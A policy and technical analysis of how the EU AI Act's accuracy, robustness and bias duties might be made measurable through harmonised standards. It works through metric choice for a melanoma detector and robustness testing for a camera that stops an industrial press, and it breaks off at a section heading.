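# Can the EU AI Act's accuracy, robustness and bias requirements be made measurable?

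## What the Act requires and who writes the tests

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union regulation that sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and sets rules for each level. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and puts few obligations on most systems. Its strictest product rules apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or the triage of emergency calls, or if it forms part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I). The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Before placing the system on the market, the provider must establish that it meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider makes this assessment itself, without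 an outside body.

The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure enough, and its provider to look for bias and reduce it, but it specifies no numbers for any of these requirements. It leaves the detail to technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have assigned to a joint committee, JTC 21, to write.

### The duties in Articles 10 and 15

Article 15 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that they reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life cycle. The Act does not define "appropriate". Because the obligation covers the whole life cycle, a good test result before the sale is not enough if performance drifts when the system processes new data.

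Robustness in Article 15 means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Cybersecurity means resilience to outsiders who try to change the system's use, outputs or performance. The article lists attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and model evasion (inputs crafted to make the model err). Both requirements are relative, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults and defences against attack must suit the circumstances and the risks. Article 15 sets no common measures and only instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

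The Act addresses bias mainly in Article 10, which covers data. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. The article sets no limit on how large a difference between groups can be.

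The Act is more exact about what the provider must document. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the level of accuracy, with its metrics, and the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that testing has established, along with performance for specific groups where appropriate. Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, adds metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts", signed and dated test reports, the degree of accuracy for specific groups, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system. So although Article 10's bias duty concerns the data, the documentation must also include figures on the system's effects. Equality bodies, the national authorities that promote equal treatment, could use these figures. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from their European network, Equinet,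 has chapters on bias in performance measures, on bias in data requirements, and on whether standards will decide when a system is too biased.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The provider sets these metrics and thresholds itself, before testing.

### Three senses of "measurable"

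Calling a requirement measurable can mean that it has a named metric, that the metric can be measured with known uncertainty, or that an acceptance threshold has been set. To see the difference, suppose a provider sells a system that listens to emergency calls and flags the life-threatening ones.

Naming a metric determines which quantity the system is judged on. The obvious choice is sensitivity, the share of life-threatening calls that the system flags. The provider could instead report the share of flags that are correct, and a change that improves one of these figures often worsens the other.

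How far off the result could be depends partly on the number of test calls. If the system flags 190 of 200 life-threatening calls, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the result) runs from about 91% to 97%. If it flags 1,900 of 2,000, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to about 94% to 96%. Testing more calls of the same kind reduces error from chance, but not error from mislabelled calls or from taking every call from one city.

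An acceptance threshold defines which values pass. If the threshold is 93%, the larger test is enough to decide whether the system passes, but the smaller one is not, because its interval includes values on both sides of 93%. Testing cannot determine what the threshold should be. Somebody has to choose it by weighing missed heart attacks against ambulances sent unnecessarily.

The Act requires a named metric for accuracy, contains almost nothing on measurement uncertainty, and requires a threshold but lets the provider set its value. Standards could specify the metric, how to handle uncertainty, or the threshold value.

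### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their sister body ETSI writes at the European Commission's request to support a law. According to the Commission's guidance on AI standards, JTC 21 drafts the text, CEN and CENELEC publish it, and the Commission then reviews it against the Act. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system that complies with the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that an authority that doubts the system must prove it does not conform. Providers may use their own solution instead, but they must describe and justify it in the technical documentation.

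The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to each standard maps its clauses to those requirements. For example, the public sample of the logging draft, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, has numbered clauses on what the provider "shall" do and ends with an Annex ZA that relates them to the regulation. The wording of the clauses matters because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. If a clause on accuracy tells the provider to choose a suitable threshold and justify it, and the provider does so, an authority that finds the threshold too low must rebut that presumption.

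The Commission set out what it wants from JTC 21 in a standardisation request of May 2023, which it updated in June 2025 as C(2025) 3871. The request covers ten areas: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Unlike accuracy and robustness, bias has no item of its own. It fits best under datasets, even though some bias comes from design choices in the algorithm rather than from the data.

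The drafters are experts from industry, academia and civil society who join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, puts the number of eligible JTC 21 participants in a spring 2025 survey at 195 and notes that all ongoing projects are confidential. Outsiders see a text when it reaches public enquiry, when national members comment and vote. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

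### Criteria in place of numbers

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, set out what the standards should contain in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief that does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position. According to the brief, standards must set clear requirements that an assessor can verify, because a document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. Standards should protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and cover the product from first design to use in the field, not only the organisation behind it. They should also apply across sectors, keep up with current techniques such as generative AI, and address trade-offs between requirements openly.

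Some of these aims conflict, because a clause precise enough to contain a number will seldom suit both a tool that filters CVs and a surgical robot. For accuracy, the JRC accepts that it "may not be possible" for standards to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to define in full how to measure them. It instead proposes general requirements for how providers make these choices. The standard should state the criteria and priorities for selecting metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, the methods that make the measurement reliable, and the evidence that providers must document, so that their choices are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". Standards for particular kinds of system, such as language processing or computer vision, can then add specifics.

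The JRC treats the other requirements similarly, with some differences. For robustness, it wants standards to define the technical conditions and environments in which a provider tests, since a robustness score means little without them. For cybersecurity, new threats keep appearing, so it asks for security objectives and ways to verify them by testing instead of a list of concrete measures set in advance. Those objectives should apply mainly to the whole system, because defences inside the model may be imperfect. For data, it asks for methods to measure representativeness, correctness and completeness, and for evidence that the provider's quality metrics suit the case.

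Most of this is procedural. It governs how to choose, measure and document, but does not set the value. Such rules can still have force. For instance, a clause requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to clear the threshold would be easy to check, and the smaller emergency-call test above would not meet it. But two providers of the same kind of system could follow the same clauses, set different thresholds and both conform. The draft standard on risk management explicitly takes this approach. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Risk Management*, a summary from an EU-backed standards programme, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

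The JRC's 2023 *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* examined the standards then on the committee's list, while the Act was still a proposal. The 2024 brief is based on the final law and covers what new standards must contain. It keeps the earlier finding that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, not the people whom the AI affects. A company managing risk to itself can set its error threshold by what errors cost the company, but a threshold under the Act must take into account the harm to people such as the caller whose heart attack the system missed. The JRC therefore expects documents written in Europe to contain most of the general requirements, with international standards in support.

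### Where the drafts stand in December 2026

JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group for six of the most delayed standards and a new target of the last quarter of 2026. In 2026 the legislators postponed the high-risk duties through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gives the missing standards as one of its reasons. The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

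One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has been cited in the Official Journal. It failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but it was published by July, and the Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers how a provider organises its work, not how well a system performs.

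Accuracy and robustness were first covered by a single draft, prEN 18229-2. It was the second part of a "trustworthiness framework" whose first part covered logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's project register, shows the original scope in May 2025. In February 2026 the working group had a final version of the accuracy and robustness text ready for the Commission to see before the enquiry. The numbering then changed. The draft that went to enquiry on 28 May as Part 1 covered only logging, and DIN dates a separate Part 3, on human oversight, from the following day. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed transparency as Part 2 and included no part for accuracy or robustness among its major projects. Accuracy and robustness returned on 4 August as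 two new projects, Part 4 and Part 5. What "18229-2" refers to therefore depends on the date of the source, and one DIN entry still pairs the old title with an abstract about transparency.

The register gives no reason for the split, but one plausible motive is to match the structure of the request. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as items three to seven of the request, and each of the five parts now covers one of these items, in the same order. This would let the Commission assess and cite each part separately, so a dispute over accuracy need not delay the part on logging.

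The bias draft is further along. It and its companion on datasets went through a three-day workshop in January 2026, and DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists a draft edition dated November. The cybersecurity draft was still in development in July. The table gives the last recorded status of each main text.

| Subject | Number | Last recorded position | Source |
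|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal, October 2026 | European Parliament Research |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | At enquiry, May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German draft edition dated January 2027 | DIN |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German draft edition dated September 2026 | DIN |
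| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | New project, August 2026; no draft listed | DIN |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | New project, August 2026; no draft listed | DIN |
| Evaluation of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | German draft edition dated November 2026 | DIN |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
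| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

It is doubtful that the accuracy standard will arrive in time. EN 18286 was cited almost nine months after its enquiry closed. At that pace, the enquiry on Part 4 would have to close by about mid-March 2027 for providers of Annex III systems to have the standard by 2 December. The working group already had a finished text in February 2026, but the logging draft's planned publication date is a full year after its enquiry began. If the standard is late, Article 15 will still apply, and providers will have to show, without any presumption in their favour, that their level of accuracy is appropriate.

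## Accuracy: a melanoma detector

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of a system's answers that are correct. The AI Act uses the word more broadly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which its developers designed it. The share of correct answers is only one possible metric for that capability, and a bad one for some tasks.

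A system that examines photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, would probably be high-risk under the AI Act, because EU law treats it as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses such a detector to show how much a provider has to decide before it can call a system accurate. The provider selects metrics, balances them against each other, measures them on representative data and sets acceptance thresholds. Each choice is partly technical and partly a judgement about which errors people should have to bear.

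### Selecting metrics

Suppose a provider tests its detector on 10,000 people, of whom 20 have melanoma. A system that always answers "no" is right about the other 9,980, so it is 99.8% accurate but misses all 20 cases. A detector with 90% sensitivity (the share of melanomas it flags) and 90% specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) finds 18 of the 20 and raises 998 false alarms. Its accuracy is 90%, almost ten percentage points lower than that of the system that always answers "no".

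James Davenport (2025), who convenes a JTC 21 working group but writes in a personal capacity, gives a similar example in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*. He imagines a cancer that affects 1% of people and a test that finds every case but wrongly flags 2% of the healthy. That test makes nearly twice as many errors as one that always answers "no".

The table compares the two systems above with another detector, B, which raises fewer alarms and misses more melanomas. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a kind of average that is low if either is low.

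| | Always "no" | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Melanomas found, of 20 | 0 | 18 | 16 |
| False alarms | 0 | 998 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% | 89% |
| Precision | undefined | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| F1 score | 0% | 3.5% | 13.6% |

A standard can rule out the worst of these choices. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the March 2026 enquiry draft of the computer vision standard prEN 18281, defines around forty metrics and states that none is universal. Where one class is much rarer than another, it requires balanced accuracy, averaging across classes or another established correction, so a provider could not rely on the 99.8%. It also requires every metric to be fully reproducible, and it requires safeguards against undefined results, such as the precision of a system that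 never raises an alarm. These rules do not determine whether A or B is the better detector.

### Balancing missed melanomas against false alarms

Detector A finds two more melanomas than B and raises 798 more false alarms. It is therefore better only if missing one melanoma is worse than raising about 400 false alarms. A false alarm causes anxiety and an unnecessary examination, while a missed melanoma can leave a patient untreated.

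A metric can include this judgement by multiplying the penalty for a missed case by a factor that reflects its relative importance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even assuming such a factor exists is a moral position, since it means that a death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service.

Any combined score weights missed melanomas against false alarms, even if the provider didn't choose the weighting. Plain accuracy counts the two errors equally. Balanced accuracy counts one missed melanoma as much as 499 false alarms in this population, because there are 499 healthy people for every person with melanoma. This ratio depends only on how rare melanoma is in the test data, not on the harm each error causes. If half the people tested had melanoma, it would be one to one. Because of the 499-to-one weighting, A scores slightly higher than B on balanced accuracy.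 B scores far higher on F1.

A variant of the F1 score has a parameter, β, that shifts the weight between precision and sensitivity. Its effect is not linear, so an outside assessor would struggle to work out the provider's priorities from the score. A weighted sum is easier to interpret but becomes unwieldy with many metrics. Reporting each metric separately is the most transparent option, but the provider then has to set a threshold for each one, which involves the same trade-off.

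The Act requires accuracy figures for specific groups but does not explicitly require separate figures for each type of error. A standard could easily require them. If providers had to report four counts (melanomas found, melanomas missed, false alarms and healthy people correctly cleared), anyone could calculate every metric in the table and apply their own weighting.

### Measuring sensitivity

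A metrologist, a specialist in measurement, would consider "90% sensitivity" incomplete. The provider must also state exactly what it measured, which reference it compared the detector's answers with, and how uncertain the result is.

Sensitivity can be calculated per person, per mole or per photograph. Ten photographs of one patient's melanoma provide much less evidence than one photograph from each of ten patients. If photographs of the same patient's melanoma are in both the training and test data, the result may also overstate how well the detector will do on new patients. Splitting the data by patient avoids this, although Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that it makes the test set harder to balance for image properties. Sensitivity also depends on the cut-off, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the cut-off finds more melanomas but raises more false alarms,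 so a declared sensitivity means little unless the provider also states the cut-off and the specificity at that cut-off.

The reference labels are a harder problem. Laboratory examination of removed tissue gives the most reliable label, but doctors mostly remove moles that look suspicious. For the others, the label is a doctor's opinion or the absence of a later diagnosis. Suppose a detector finds 180 of 200 labelled melanomas but misses another 50 that were wrongly labelled harmless. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity is 180 out of 250, or 72%, and nobody could tell this from the test results.

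Even with perfect labels, chance affects the result, as it does with the emergency calls. If a detector finds 18 of 20 melanomas, the 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that works well in small samples, runs from about 70% to 97%. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval is about 85% to 93%. Only the larger test shows that the sensitivity is above 80%. If 20 in 10,000 people have melanoma, finding 200 cases means testing about 100,000 people. Specificity is much easier to measure, because 9,980 of every 10,000 people tested are healthy. With that many, the interval around a specificity of 90% is only about 89.4% to 90.6%.

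A rule on uncertainty would therefore also need a rule on test size. Without one, a small test could reject most good detectors along with the weak ones. Suppose a standard required the lower end of the interval for sensitivity to be above 80%. In a test with 20 melanomas, a detector would have to find all of them, because 19 out of 20 gives a lower end of 76%. A detector with a true sensitivity of 90% would do that only about 12% of the time. With 200 melanomas, it would need to find 172, and the same detector would pass about 97% of the time.

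A provider could avoid screening 100,000 people by collecting confirmed melanomas from clinics. But on a test set of 200 melanomas and 200 harmless moles, detector A would have a precision of 90%, compared with 1.8% in the general population. Its measured sensitivity could also be too high if the melanomas that reach a clinic are larger or easier to recognise than those in the population.

The usual remedy is stratified sampling, which keeps the shares of chosen characteristics, such as sex, age and ethnicity, the same in each part of the data. Stratifying by several characteristics at once takes a very large dataset. In a smaller one, the overall shares can be right while particular combinations, such as older women with dark skin, are almost absent, which also matters for error rates by group. Less obvious characteristics, such as the type of camera, can matter too. Bootstrapping, which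 repeatedly redraws the test set from the available data to see how much the score varies, cannot make up for patients who were never in the data.

### Metrology institutes and Article 15(2)

The Wilson interval accounts only for chance. In other fields, metrologists use an international guide, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), to combine all known sources of error into one statement of uncertainty. *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence*, a topic in the 2025 research call of EURAMET, the European association of metrology institutes, proposed extending the GUM to AI. Researchers would have added the uncertainty that comes from the model and its data, and tried the method on at least three applications in medicine, other high-risk fields or metrology itself. They would also have developed benchmark procedures with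 standardised real-world data and a way to calculate the risk of a wrong pass or fail decision, and shared the results with JTC 21 and others. According to EURAMET, the lack of generally accepted metrics is holding back standards for the technical side of AI testing.

EURAMET's *Selected Research Topics (SRTs) for Metrology Partnership Call 2025 Regulation* lists the project as "Not Funded", along with a proposal for AI benchmark data on neurodegenerative diseases. EURAMET has since planned a workshop on commonly agreed metrics for autumn 2026. *Building Trustworthy AI for European Science*, also from EURAMET, describes the workshop as preparation for future research. Projects in the 2025 call could last up to three years, and a successor of that length starting in 2027 would finish after the duties for medical devices begin in August 2028.

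National metrology institutes are building up their own capacity in AI. Germany's PTB is bringing its work together in a competence centre called "AI and Metrology", according to Metrology News. In Britain, NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* argues that these institutes should take a leading part in building confidence in AI. NPL has also announced a Centre for AI Measurement as an independent national resource. The AI Standards Hub argues that the institutes' independence lets them test products from competing companies without a stake in the result. Independent testing would be most useful for Annex III systems, because their providers mostly do their own assessments.

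Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act formally makes metrology institutes partners of the Commission in encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. The European Commission's *Recital 74* mentions this role alongside EU law on weighing scales and measuring instruments. Legislators do set maximum permissible errors for those instruments. They can because a kilogram is the same in every shop, whereas the mix of patients and moles differs from clinic to clinic.

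In 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues considered it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks for high-risk systems, or what form they would take. MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* reports that the Commission's research arm has published six studies with methods and benchmarks for general-purpose AI models. A different part of the Act covers those models.

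Even a benchmark, meaning a fixed test dataset with a metric, would not settle the matter. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a JRC review of about 100 studies that criticise AI benchmarks, describes a model that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. The model had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance dropped by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. A melanoma detector could make the same kind of mistake if, for example, doctors had drawn pen marks around the suspicious moles.

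Other studies in the review found that most clinical benchmarks did not match what medical staff needed, and that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results. Developers can also optimise a model for a known test. Davenport compares this to carmakers programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. Keeping the test data secret would help prevent this, but would not fix unrepresentative patients or wrong labels. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot be regulators' only or even main source of assurance. They think a standard way to judge which benchmarks are trustworthy is needed more than standard benchmarks.

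### Can a standard set the threshold?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work", given the range of high-risk uses and the value judgements involved. Their example supports this. A detector that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologist, but a lower level of performance may be enough for one that only supports family doctors who see the general population. Comparison with people raises further questions, such as whether the detector must match the average dermatologist or the best one, and whether it must do so on every metric. There is nothing to compare it with if the procedure is entirely new.

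The sensitivity a detector needs depends strongly on how common melanoma is among the people examined. Suppose a provider accepts at most one missed melanoma per 5,000 people examined. In the population above, that allows two misses among 20 melanomas, so the detector needs a sensitivity of 90%. In a clinic where 200 of every 10,000 patients have melanoma, the same criterion allows two misses among 200, so the detector needs a sensitivity of 99%. A single sensitivity threshold would therefore be too strict in one setting or too lenient in the other. The provider would also have to choose the limit of one in 5,000 itself, because CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* requires criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set the level.

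Numerical thresholds can still be justified for narrow tasks. The European Commission asked for metrics that measure accuracy "against suitably defined levels" for certain systems where justified, which leaves room for thresholds tied to a particular purpose. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) prefer threshold-based standards for some requirements because they let providers choose how to reach the required level, while prescribing the method can hold back innovation. Kilian runs an AI testing company, which could gain from such standards, but the argument does not depend on that. Davenport describes the ideal as a simple requirement with a matching test, such as requiring a seat-belt clip to stay closed under a stated force.

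The drafts for specific tasks come closer to this than the JRC's general criteria for choosing thresholds, but they don't set pass marks. The computer vision draft gives typical ranges for its metrics to help users interpret a score. As Davenport described it in September 2025, the language draft, ISO/IEC 23282, gave guide values for BLEU, which scores a machine translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. Readers usually don't recognise a text that scores below 10 as a translation, and they usually consider one that scores above 40 high-quality.

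These guide values also show the limits of a fixed pass mark. BLEU scores are usually lower for languages with many word forms, even when the perceived quality is the same, so a pass mark of 40 could reject good translations into Finnish. The drafters also hadn't settled how large a test should be. Davenport called this an unknown area even for the simple task of identifying a language, since five words are enough to tell English from French, but telling American from British English takes far more.

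The claim that uniform thresholds cannot work is therefore convincing for a general accuracy standard, which has to cover everything from CV filters to medical devices. It is weaker for a narrow standard, such as one for detectors that help family doctors decide which adults to refer to a dermatologist, tested against tissue-confirmed diagnoses. Such a standard would fix the purpose, population and reference labels, which account for most of the variation. Someone would still have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each melanoma found. Health authorities already face similar decisions when they plan cancer screening. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standards bodies usually avoid such decisions, so the number would probably have to come from a medical regulator or the Commission.

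A general standard could still set a minimum for any system that sorts cases into two groups. It could require the lower end of the confidence interval for balanced accuracy to be above 50%, the score of a system that always gives the same answer. This is a low minimum that both detectors in the table would meet, but it would exclude the system with 99.8% accuracy.

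## Robustness and cybersecurity: a camera that stops a machine

Suppose a camera films the area around an industrial press, and the press stops whenever the camera's neural network detects a person. The camera's accuracy is how well it detects people in normal conditions. Its robustness is how well it still detects them when the lens is dirty, the sun shines into it, some pixels fail or a worker wears unfamiliar clothing.

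The Digital Omnibus has changed how the law treats this camera. The explainer *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, gives vision systems that detect humans as an example of AI whose technical requirements will now come from the Machinery Regulation instead of directly from the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 15, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a camera that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the new requirements, so the standards on robustness and cybersecurity still matter to its provider.

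### Specifying the disturbances

The international standards body ISO (2025) circulated for comment a draft standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, that defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that a provider must first specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand. Otherwise, a claim that the camera is "98% robust" could mean that it detects 98% of people through a dirty lens, or that 98% of its answers stay the same when a tester adds faint noise to the image.

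The size of the disturbance matters as much as its type. A provider can express dirt as the share of the lens it covers, glare as the intensity and angle of the light, and a sensor fault as the number of dead pixels. Unfamiliar clothing has no such scale, so the provider can only list garments, such as rain capes or reflective suits, and collect images of people wearing them.

The provider also needs to decide how much performance loss to tolerate. One method in ISO's draft is to measure performance with and without the disturbance and to call the system robust if the drop is below a threshold. This can favour the worse camera. Suppose camera A detects 99.9% of people through a clean lens and 99.5% through a dirty one, while camera B detects 95% and 94.9%. If the largest permitted drop is 0.2 percentage points, B passes and A fails, although B misses 51 of every 1,000 people through a dirty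 lens and A misses five. The provider therefore needs to combine a limit on the drop with a minimum level of performance under the disturbance.

The draft is stricter about procedure than about threshold values. Providers must set and justify thresholds before the assessment, and test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones. Glare and a dirty lens together, for example, may be much worse than either alone. But a provider that sets no threshold at the outset may set one during development, taking into account how the system already performs. This makes it easy to choose a threshold the system will meet.

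Robustness can also come from outside the network. ISO's draft allows for a system that detects a disturbance and hands control to an operator. The camera could similarly detect when its lens is too dirty and stop the press, and the provider would then test how reliably it does so. The provider would also need to limit unnecessary stops, because a camera that stopped the press at every speck of dust would pass any test that counted only missed people.

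### Local robustness

Researchers often use a narrower definition that they can state mathematically. A network *f* is locally robust around an image *x* if its output stays the same for every image within a distance ε of *x*:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with distance(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε.

A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, every pixel may become up to two steps lighter or darker. Most pixels can then take five values. A black-and-white image with a million pixels therefore has about 5^1,000,000 permitted variants, a number with roughly 699,000 digits, which is too many for any tester to try.

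This definition covers faint noise well but fits most factory disturbances poorly. A speck of dirt can change a pixel from white to black, a difference of 255, and a brighter lamp can raise every pixel by 20, so neither falls within an ε of 2. Setting ε to 255 would include every possible image, with and without people, and no useful camera can give the same answer to all of them. An alternative is to define the permitted images by a physical change. ISO's standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a car that must still be classified as a car after any rotation of up to five degrees.

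Local robustness also applies only to the image the test starts from. Showing that the camera is robust around a photograph of one worker doesn't show that it is robust around a photograph of another. A global property would cover all possible inputs. ISO mentions aircraft collision avoidance as a field where engineers can specify one, because each input has a meaning, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The camera's inputs are pixels, and no formula defines which combinations of pixels show a person.

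### Tests, samples and proofs

Providers can support a claim of robustness with three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What a pass establishes | Where it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on chosen disturbances | Performance is good enough under the chosen disturbances, at the chosen sizes | Any system that testers can run |
| Statistical sampling | The failure rate is probably below a stated limit for the sampled mix of conditions | Any system that testers can run often enough |
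| Formal proof | No input in a defined set changes the output | Networks that verification tools can handle, with disturbances that a formula can describe |

ISO's statistical draft covers testing with chosen disturbances and testing by sampling. In one sampling method, the provider sets a threshold probability in advance, and the system passes if its estimated probability of failure is below that threshold. The draft also describes ways to estimate the smallest disturbance that would change a network's answer, but recommends them only for comparing networks, so these estimates shouldn't serve as pass marks.

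ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal proof. An engineer describes the network mathematically, states the property it should have and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For example, suppose a toy network takes two pixels, *a* and *b*, and stops the press if 3*a* − 2*b* is above 0.5. For an image with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, the score is 1.1. If ε is 0.1, *a* is at least 0.4 and *b* at most 0.3, so the score cannot fall below 0.6. This proves that the press stops for every permitted image. If ε is 0.2, the image with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4 is a counterexample, because its score is 0.1 and the press does not stop.

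In a larger network, a tool that tracks only the range of each value can fail to reach a conclusion. If two neurons always carry the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but their ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. Exact methods avoid this problem but become slow as networks grow. ISO describes methods for several types of network, including transformers, whose attention layers are particularly hard to verify. It also warns that formal methods can be hard to scale.

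Researchers compare the tools in an annual competition. The 2025 edition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition again compared tools on scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A provider would find it much easier to prove something about a small network that processes a few distance readings than about one that processes full camera images.

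None of these documents gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Europe has adopted Part 1 of the series as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), but it is only an overview of existing methods. The whole series is also limited to neural networks, while the Act covers other kinds of AI.

### What 3,000 trials establish

Suppose testers sample 3,000 approaches to the press at random from a defined mix of people, clothing, lighting and dirt, and the camera detects the person every time. They can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which doesn't mean it is zero. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of 3,000 detections in a row would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%.

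That is a measurement with a metric and a known uncertainty, but the limit may still be too high. If people approach the press 200 times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean one missed person every five days on average. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent. Thirty images of the same approach provide far less evidence than thirty separate approaches, as with repeated photographs of one melanoma.

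The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 trials had strong glare. Thirty successes show only that the failure rate in glare is below about 9.5%. If the true rate were 9%, glare would add 0.09 percentage points to the overall failure rate in the test, which is below the limit. But in a factory where low sun causes glare in half of all approaches, the same camera would miss at least 4.5% of people. If no trial included a reflective suit, the test provides no evidence of how often the camera misses people wearing one.

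The result can also go out of date. Before installing the network in the camera, the provider may reduce its numerical precision to run it on a small chip, and this can change the network's answers. ISO's draft recommends checking the effect of such changes statistically. Once the camera is in use, the provider must regularly collect representative data and test against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

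### When someone searches for the failure

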